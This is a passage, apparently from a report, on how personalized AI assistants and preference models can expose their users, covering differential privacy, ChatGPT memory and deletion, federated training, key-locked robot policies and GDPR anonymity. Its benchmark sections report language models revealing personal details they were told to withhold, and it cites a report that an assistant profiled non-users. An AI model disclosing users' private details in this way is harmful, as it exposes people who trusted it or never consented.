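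Joint differential privacy avoids the conflict by changing who the attacker is. It lets Ana's own results depend on her data as much as they like, and limits only what other people's results disclose about her. Let M_(−i) be everything that people other than person i receive. For any two datasets that differ only in person i's data, the definition requires

Pr[M_(−i)(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M_(−i)(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

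The guarantee holds even if all the other customers compare what they received. Wu and colleagues say researchers had already used the guarantee for simpler kinds of reinforcement learning.

Reward models that combine shared features with personal weights suit this definition well. The company trains the shared features on everyone's comparisons, adding enough noise to protect each person's full set of comparisons. It then fits Ana's weights to her own comparisons without noise and gives the result only to her. Ben's assistant depends on Ana's data only through the shared features, so the guarantee for those features also covers everything Ben sees. A model for a cluster of similar customers would need its own protection, because each member receives a model trained partly on the others' data.

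Joint differential privacy does not protect Ana from the company, from a thief who steals her weights, or from people who see what her assistant writes. A restaurant that deals with her assistant could still work out that she is vegetarian. If the company publishes a copy of her assistant with her name removed, everyone else receives it, so the guarantee fails completely.

### Who pays for the noise

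The same amount of noise affects rare preferences more than common ones. Suppose 10,000 customers train the shared features, clipping limits each customer's push to 1, and the noise is typically about 10. If 6,000 customers want shorter answers, their pushes can add up to 6,000, and the noise is negligible. If eight customers want answers in rhyme, their pushes add up to at most 8, which the noise can easily hide. The shared model may then never learn a feature for rhyme, and those eight customers' personal weights can't make up for this, even if the company fits them without any noise.

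There is good evidence for this effect in other kinds of models. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. For example, it widened the existing accuracy gap between white and Black faces in a model that classified faces by gender.

Some private preference methods exclude people with unusual preferences by design. In each training step of AUP-RLHF, a person always counts if at least two-thirds of the people in the batch have average pushes similar to theirs, and never counts if fewer than half do. Someone whose taste is far from the majority's may therefore have no influence on the model. Gao and Yang's method discards clusters with too few comparisons, because the smallest cluster determines how much privacy the others get. Both rules allow the methods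 to add less noise, but neither paper reports separate results for people with unusual preferences.

No published study appears to have measured this loss of accuracy in a preference model, although a test would be simple. Researchers could train a personalized model on Dong and colleagues' eight simulated users at several privacy budgets and check whether accuracy falls first for the user who usually disagreed with the majority. The result matters because people who disagree with the majority are probably the easiest to detect in a model trained without differential privacy, so those who may benefit most from the protection may also lose the most accuracy to the noise.

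## How can an assistant adapt to one person without exposing that person?

The best-known assistants seem to personalize mainly by keeping notes about their users and reading those notes before answering. Noise added during training does not protect them.

### What today's assistants keep

ChatGPT can draw on a person's past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It used to save notes only during a conversation, mostly when someone told it to remember something. Since April 2025, it has also reviewed old chats in the background to choose what to remember, a process OpenAI calls dreaming. OpenAI's help pages on memory and data controls don't mention a user vector or adapter trained for a single customer.

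A separate setting controls whether OpenAI trains on conversations, so turning memory off does not turn training off. On personal accounts, this setting is on by default, as OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains. While it is on, OpenAI may train shared models on a person's chats and on what ChatGPT has remembered about them. By default, OpenAI does not train on customers' content from business accounts, school accounts or the programming interface.

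OpenAI's training opt-out has an exception that is important for preference models. If a person who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The click carries at most one bit, but the conversation may mention an employer or an illness. People who have opted out cannot rate an answer without allowing OpenAI to train on the text.

Meta has made privacy central to Muse, its personal assistant. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, describes this as a major shift for a company built on customer data. But TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), citing internal instructions, reports that Muse maps its users and their contacts, including people who do not use Muse, and shares anonymized insights across its system. Those non-users may not know that there is anything to object to. Anonymizing an insight protects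 people better when it fits many of them. "Prefers short emails" fits millions, while "is changing Parkinson's medication at 35" may fit one person in a city.

### What deleting removes

Suppose a user told ChatGPT that she is vegetarian and now wants it to forget. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring it up less but deletes nothing. ChatGPT may also have saved a note from the chat, and deleting either one doesn't delete the other. To remove the fact, she has to delete both, along with any file that mentions it, and disconnect any app that contains it. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. She can't easily check that she has found everything, because the summary of memories that ChatGPT shows her leaves some out.

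Deleting notes also does not undo training that has already used them. An assistant that learns from experience can also copy information from its notes into other places. Lin and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that stores a user's medical restriction and uses it to propose an appointment. The restriction may then shape a revised set of instructions, a summary, or a reusable "skill" the assistant writes for itself. Deleting the original record leaves all of these in place, so the assistant may still act on the restriction even after it stops mentioning it. Developers won't know which items to remove unless they have recorded where each one came from.

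A user vector has the same problem and is harder to inspect. The developer can't remove a preference from a vector by deleting one line, and instead has to delete the comparisons that revealed the preference and fit the vector again. Refitting takes little compute when the personal part is a few weights, but a lot when it is a whole model.

### Who could learn what

The storage designs differ mainly in whom the person has to trust.

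| Where the preferences are | What the company can learn | What a thief can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Readable notes on the company's servers | Everything in the notes | The same, without needing a model |
| A user vector or adapter on the company's servers | The vector, and the choices behind it if the company kept them | How the person would choose, if the thief also has the shared model |
| A user vector or adapter on the person's device | Little, if the device also runs the model | Everything, if the thief has the unlocked device |
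| Federated training | Each device's updates, unless encryption hides them | Traces in the shared model |
| Weights locked with a personal key | Whatever it saw during training | Only default behavior, if the lock holds |

No row changes what other people can infer from the assistant's answers.

Keeping the vector on the phone gives only limited privacy if the company's servers run the model, because the phone has to send the vector, or something computed from it, with every request. Small models can run entirely on a phone, but the strongest assistants cannot. Lin and colleagues add that local storage stops protecting people once summaries of their conversations enter a shared collection of skills. The anonymized insights that Muse shares may raise the same problem.

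Access control lets only Ana's account use Ana's vector. It is simple and stops the former colleague, but it does not protect against the company's employees or a court order, and it fails if the company publishes the tuned model.

### Sharing updates instead of choices

Federated training leaves the choices on people's devices. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, apply it to learning from human feedback. A server sends every device the current shared model. Each device trains its copy on its owner's feedback and returns only the change in the weights. The server averages these changes, updates the shared model and starts another round. The reward on each device is

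R = R₀ + λH,

where R₀ is the ordinary reward, H is the owner's feedback, and λ sets how much that feedback counts.

In one experiment, ten devices held the film ratings of ten real people, and a program turned the ratings into simulated feedback. After five rounds, accuracy at predicting whether someone would give a film at least four stars rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. The model ranked films much better for some people than for others, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.61. In another experiment, five simulated review sites jointly trained GPT-2 to write film reviews with a chosen sentiment. The average reward exceeded that of ordinary centralized training after about 1,500 samples, but this result comes from a single run.

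Both experiments measure usefulness. Fan and colleagues report no attack on the updates and leave differential privacy to future work. An update can reveal a lot. In the earlier example, Ana's first push was (1.5, 0.5), so a server that receives it learns that she cares more about brevity than formality.

Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, can hide individual updates by letting the server compute only their sum. Ben's update was (−0.5, 1.5), so the server would get (1, 2) and could not tell which preferences were Ana's and which were Ben's. Ben could still recover Ana's update by subtracting his own from the sum, but no single participant could do this with 10,000 people in the sum. Federated training avoids collecting everyone's choices in one place, but the finished model, like any shared model, may still contain traces of its contributors, so user inference may still work.

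### Locking preferences with a key

*Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) describes PRoP, a method intended to make a shared robot reveal each user's preferences only to that user. Each user has a key, such as a password, that makes the robot follow their preferences, for example by making their preferred sandwich. If the key is wrong or missing, the robot behaves as it did before anyone personalized it.

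A small neural network, the key encoder, turns the key k into a list of multipliers δ(k), one for each input to a layer of the policy. If z is the input to the layer, W its weights and b a constant, the layer's output becomes

f(W · diag(δ(k)) · z + b),

where diag(δ(k)) · z means multiplying each input by its own multiplier, and f is the layer's usual nonlinear function. Suppose a layer just adds its two inputs, which are 2 and 1. Without a key the sum is 3. If Ana's key gives the multipliers 0.9 and −0.5, the sum is 1.3, and the robot's next movement may differ.

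Training rewards the policy for following Ana's preferences when it receives her key, and for default behavior otherwise. There are too many other keys to try them all, so each training step uses a sample of random keys, some keys very close to Ana's, and no key. The close keys matter because neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike. Without them, the policy might partly follow Ana's preferences when given a nearly correct key.

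Christie and colleagues tested PRoP in three simulated tasks, averaging over 100 runs and using keys of 128 bits:

- a robot that imitates demonstrations and goes to a different place for the right key
- a robot arm that learns by reinforcement to reach a different target
- a classifier of handwritten digits that adds a fixed number to its answer.

When a key was wrong by a single bit, PRoP leaked much less than an ordinary network that takes the key as an extra input, and much less than a type of autoencoder. Its advantage was largest in the more complex tasks, and in the simplest imitation task it did about as well as the ordinary network.

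One network can adapt to only a limited number of people. Christie and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that when every user wanted a different relabeling of the digits, performance stayed level up to about 16 users and then fell steadily until 512. A single shared network therefore suits a family better than a company with a million customers.

In a study of PRoP, 12 people each chose a password and ordered a sandwich. A robot arm then assembled sandwiches using the participant's key, a random key, and a key that differed from the participant's by one bit. PRoP leaked significantly less than the autoencoder. It also matched orders to keys better on average than both rivals, but not significantly better than each of them. The leakage score is a little odd because it also rises when the right key produces the wrong sandwich, which is a failure to personalize and exposes nobody.

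PRoP assumes that nobody can imitate another user's key. That is a strong assumption for faces and voices, which Christie and colleagues suggest as possible keys, because other people can photograph or record them. Passwords can be guessed. An attacker with a copy of the model can try keys without anyone noticing, and can tell that one has worked when the model's behavior departs from the default. The study with people used 32-bit keys, and at a million tries per second, an attacker could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities in about 72 minutes. Nobody could search all 128-bit keys, but if people choose their own passwords, an attacker could try the ten million most common ones in ten seconds at the same rate.

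The attacker might also search directly for multipliers that make the robot do something unusual, without using the key. The experiments used wrong keys that were random or one bit off, so the results do not show how well PRoP would withstand a deliberate search. Christie and colleagues considered running the model under full encryption, which would give much stronger protection, but found that it could be up to ten million times slower.

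Whoever trains the policy also sees the demonstrations. If the manufacturer trains it, the key protects the user from the next person in the kitchen but not from the manufacturer.

### Leaks that don't involve the weights

Suppose the weights are perfectly safe. Salha-Galvan and Xu distinguish four ways in which a personalized system can still expose its user.

Data-access leakage happens when the system fetches or passes on more data than the task needs. A shopping agent may send the user's home address to an outside tool even if its answer never includes the address. When ChatGPT searches the web for a restaurant, it may use remembered details, such as the person's diet, to improve the query, and whoever handles the query could then see them. An agent with access to more accounts can pass on more data. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots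 as always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects.

Inferential leakage concerns information the system infers about a person. A shopping assistant may conclude from a few searches that a customer is pregnant when she has told nobody. Personalization depends on inference, so Salha-Galvan and Xu do not count every inference as a violation. They object when a sensitive conclusion goes beyond what the task requires, especially if the system keeps it or uses it elsewhere.

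Behavioral leakage is what other people learn from the assistant's answers and actions. If a colleague looks over the customer's shoulder and sees three suggestions for prenatal vitamins, protecting the vector that produced them doesn't help. Similarly, when someone shares a ChatGPT conversation, the link leaves out the list of memories used, but the answers still reflect them.

Compositional leakage occurs only when someone combines several pieces of information that are harmless on their own. For example, a user's calendar shows that they are busy every other Thursday morning. The assistant recommends light meals for Thursday evenings, and it once advised against booking a flight in March. Together, these details suggest a course of medical treatment.

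The benchmark *CIMemories* (2025) gave language models the memories of invented users, each with more than 100 personal details, then set tasks that required sharing some details and withholding others. The worst models revealed up to 69% of the details they should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 different tasks, and 25.1% when it did each of those tasks five times. It leaked different details on different attempts at the same request, so testing each request once would have missed most of the leaks. Telling the models to be careful about privacy mostly made them share everything or nothing.

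*PrivacyBench* (2025) planted secrets in the records of simulated users. Assistants that looked up these records revealed secrets in up to 27% of conversations. An instruction to protect privacy reduced leakage to about 5%, but the assistants still retrieved the secrets and only revealed them less often. Newer models may do better on both benchmarks. But a system that retrieves a secret for every task relies on the model to withhold it every time, so even a small failure rate creates a large risk over many tasks. If an assistant had an independent 0.25% chance of revealing a given secret in each task, the probability of it revealing the secret within 400 tasks would be about 63%.

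The most reliable remedy is therefore to retrieve less personal information. For example, an assistant booking a restaurant needs the fact that its user avoids nuts, but not the letter from the user's allergist.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection law matters most when a company wants to publish a model, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The European law, the GDPR, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a company can show that its model is anonymous, it may therefore publish the model without the GDPR's duties for personal data.

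The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 when a trained model counts as anonymous. There must be only an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set or obtain it through queries. Regulators judge this case by case, considering all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. A developer can support a claim of anonymity by testing the model against attacks such as membership inference, attribute inference and extraction.

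The Board does not consider a model anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about the people whose data trained it. One example is a generative model tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate that voice. A published copy of an assistant tuned to one customer's taste seems fairly similar. It is uncertain whether regulators would treat taste like a voice, but removing the customer's name would hardly be enough if a former colleague could still identify the customer.

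A later ruling makes the answer depend more on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and passed them to a consulting firm with codes in place of names. The EU's Court of Justice held that an opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it, which seems to cover a preference comparison too. It also held that coded data can be personal data for the agency that can decode them without being personal data for everyone else. By the same reasoning, a table of user vectors remains personal data for a company that can link each vector to an account. For someone who receives only the table, the answer depends on whether they could realistically match the vectors to people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR.

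A low average attack score would be poor evidence that the likelihood of identification is insignificant. The attack can still identify a few contributors with certainty, and the law protects them as much as anyone else.

The same caution applies to published preference data. Prompts that people wrote themselves are the hardest part to make anonymous, so a developer sharing data with other researchers could publish people's choices on standard prompts and leave out the free text.

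### The case for personalizing, and the case for restraint

An assistant that ignores individual differences still follows the majority's preferences. It can fail people who often disagree with the majority, as the ordinary reward model failed one of Dong and colleagues' simulated users. People with a disability, an uncommon faith or an unusual job are more likely to be in this position. Without personalization, they get a worse product, and they had no say in choosing the default.

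An assistant that forgets its users does not necessarily protect them. Someone with a medical condition has to explain it again in each new chat, which leaves a dozen descriptions in the company's logs instead of one note she could find and delete. Storing what a model learns about each person in a separate vector can also make deletion easier, because the company can delete that vector but can't easily remove one person's influence from a pooled model. The danger from these vectors is still mostly hypothetical, since few people give enough feedback to make theirs distinctive.

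One argument for collecting less personal data is that the personal part of the model added little for real people in PRISM-X and Community Alignment. A company that collects intimate data for such a small improvement is asking its customers to take a risk with almost no benefit.

The absence of successful attacks on vectors may also just mean that hardly anyone has tried. The chess models show how recognizable a person can become with enough data, and an assistant that someone uses all day for years could collect far more feedback per person than today's preference datasets contain. The people who would gain the most from personalization are also the easiest to recognize. Some of the people exposed, such as the contacts that Muse maps, never agreed to anything. A company cannot take back a model it has published, but it can add personalization later if that turns out to be safe.

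Much of this disagreement is about evidence that companies could collect. The case for limiting personalization is strongest where a personal model does no better than a good shared one, as in most of the data from real people, and weak where the shared model clearly fails someone. A sensible policy would therefore personalize where a measured benefit justifies it, instead of building a detailed profile of everyone by default.

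The kind of personal information the assistant uses also matters. Readable notes are the easiest to inspect and correct, but the written profiles in PRISM-X did worse than no personalization. A language model wrote those profiles, so instructions that people write themselves might work better. If they do, a person could get most of the benefit of personalization from a few sentences that she can see.

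### How finely to personalize

FedRLHF quantifies the trade-off between personalization and the shared model's performance using λ, the weight given to feedback. Fan and colleagues measure personalization by the KL divergence between a person's policy and the shared one. They show that as λ increases, this divergence grows at a rate of λ², while the shared model's performance on its ordinary task falls at a rate of λ.

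KL divergence also measures exposure. It is the average of log[π_Ana(y|x)/π_shared(y|x)] over the answers that Ana's assistant gives, or the average evidence per answer that it came from her assistant and not the shared one. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 per answer and an observer can compute both probabilities. Starting from even odds, the observer needs about ln(100)/0.01 ≈ 460 answers to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the company doubles λ and the divergence quadruples to 0.04, 115 answers are enough. Personalizing half as strongly would instead quadruple the number of answers needed, which may be worthwhile if Ana barely notices the difference.

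Each added feature also makes people easier to single out. In the earlier example, two features with ten levels each left about 15,000 of 1.5 million customers in every combination. Six such features would allow a million combinations, or an average of 1.5 people for each. A few harmless-looking additions, such as humor, caution, technical detail and use of examples, can therefore be enough to single out individuals. Developers should be particularly reluctant to add features for subjects, such as a town or an illness, because these narrow down the candidates faster than features for style do.

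Grouping similar people puts a firmer limit on what the personal part can reveal. With 1,000 people per group, 1.5 million customers form 1,500 groups. An attacker who learns Ana's group still has 1,000 candidates and needs about 10 more bits to find her. But everyone in the group shares the taste that the model reveals, so an attacker who already knows that Ana is a member can learn her preferences, however large the group is. People with rare tastes also fit badly into large groups. The eight customers who want answers in rhyme could join a group that ignores this wish or keep personal vectors on their own devices. A group of eight would be the worst choice, because membership would identify them as the customers with that taste.

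Limits on how much each person contributes work best when they apply only to shared training. If Ana has made 500 comparisons, the company could train the shared features on 20 of them, picked at random, and fit her own weights on all 500. This largely avoids the conflict between limiting contributions and personalizing well, and it fits with joint differential privacy. Someone may still be able to detect her contribution, as Liu and colleagues' results on Reddit users showed.

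### What to test before release

A developer should first check that each customer's personal vector is worth storing. It can ask customers to make new choices, then predict each customer's choices with their own vector, with a stranger's vector, and with no vector. If the customer's own vector predicts no better than the other two methods, the developer should delete it so that it cannot leak.

A developer can test whether contributors are detectable by leaving some consenting customers out of training and running user inference on both groups. The developer should report results separately for the people with the most unusual preferences. If the model stores a vector for each person, the developer could also have volunteers make new choices a month later, fit new vectors to those choices, and count how often the nearest stored vector belongs to the same person. Repeating this with 100,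 1,000 and 10,000 candidates would show how quickly accuracy falls.

Tests of the finished assistant need to cover more than one answer. Salha-Galvan and Xu recommend that auditors follow whole histories of use and choose each question in light of earlier answers. They also want auditors to check what information the system retrieves, which tools receive that information and what the system keeps afterwards. An outsider cannot see any of this in the answers. Companies do publish accounts of their own safeguards, such as *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), but an independent audit would need access to the system's internal records.

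Salha-Galvan and Xu argue that auditors should judge privacy and usefulness together, because an assistant with no information about its user would pass every privacy test. For a travel assistant, auditors would check that it still finds suitable hotels without access to medical records or years of old conversations.

Deletion needs a separate test. The developer can give an assistant an invented fact, such as an allergy to sesame, let it plan meals for a week, and then delete the fact the way a customer would. If the assistant still avoids sesame a month later, a copy of the fact remains somewhere. Lin and colleagues also suggest restoring the assistant from a backup and letting it learn something new before checking again, since either step can bring a deleted fact back.
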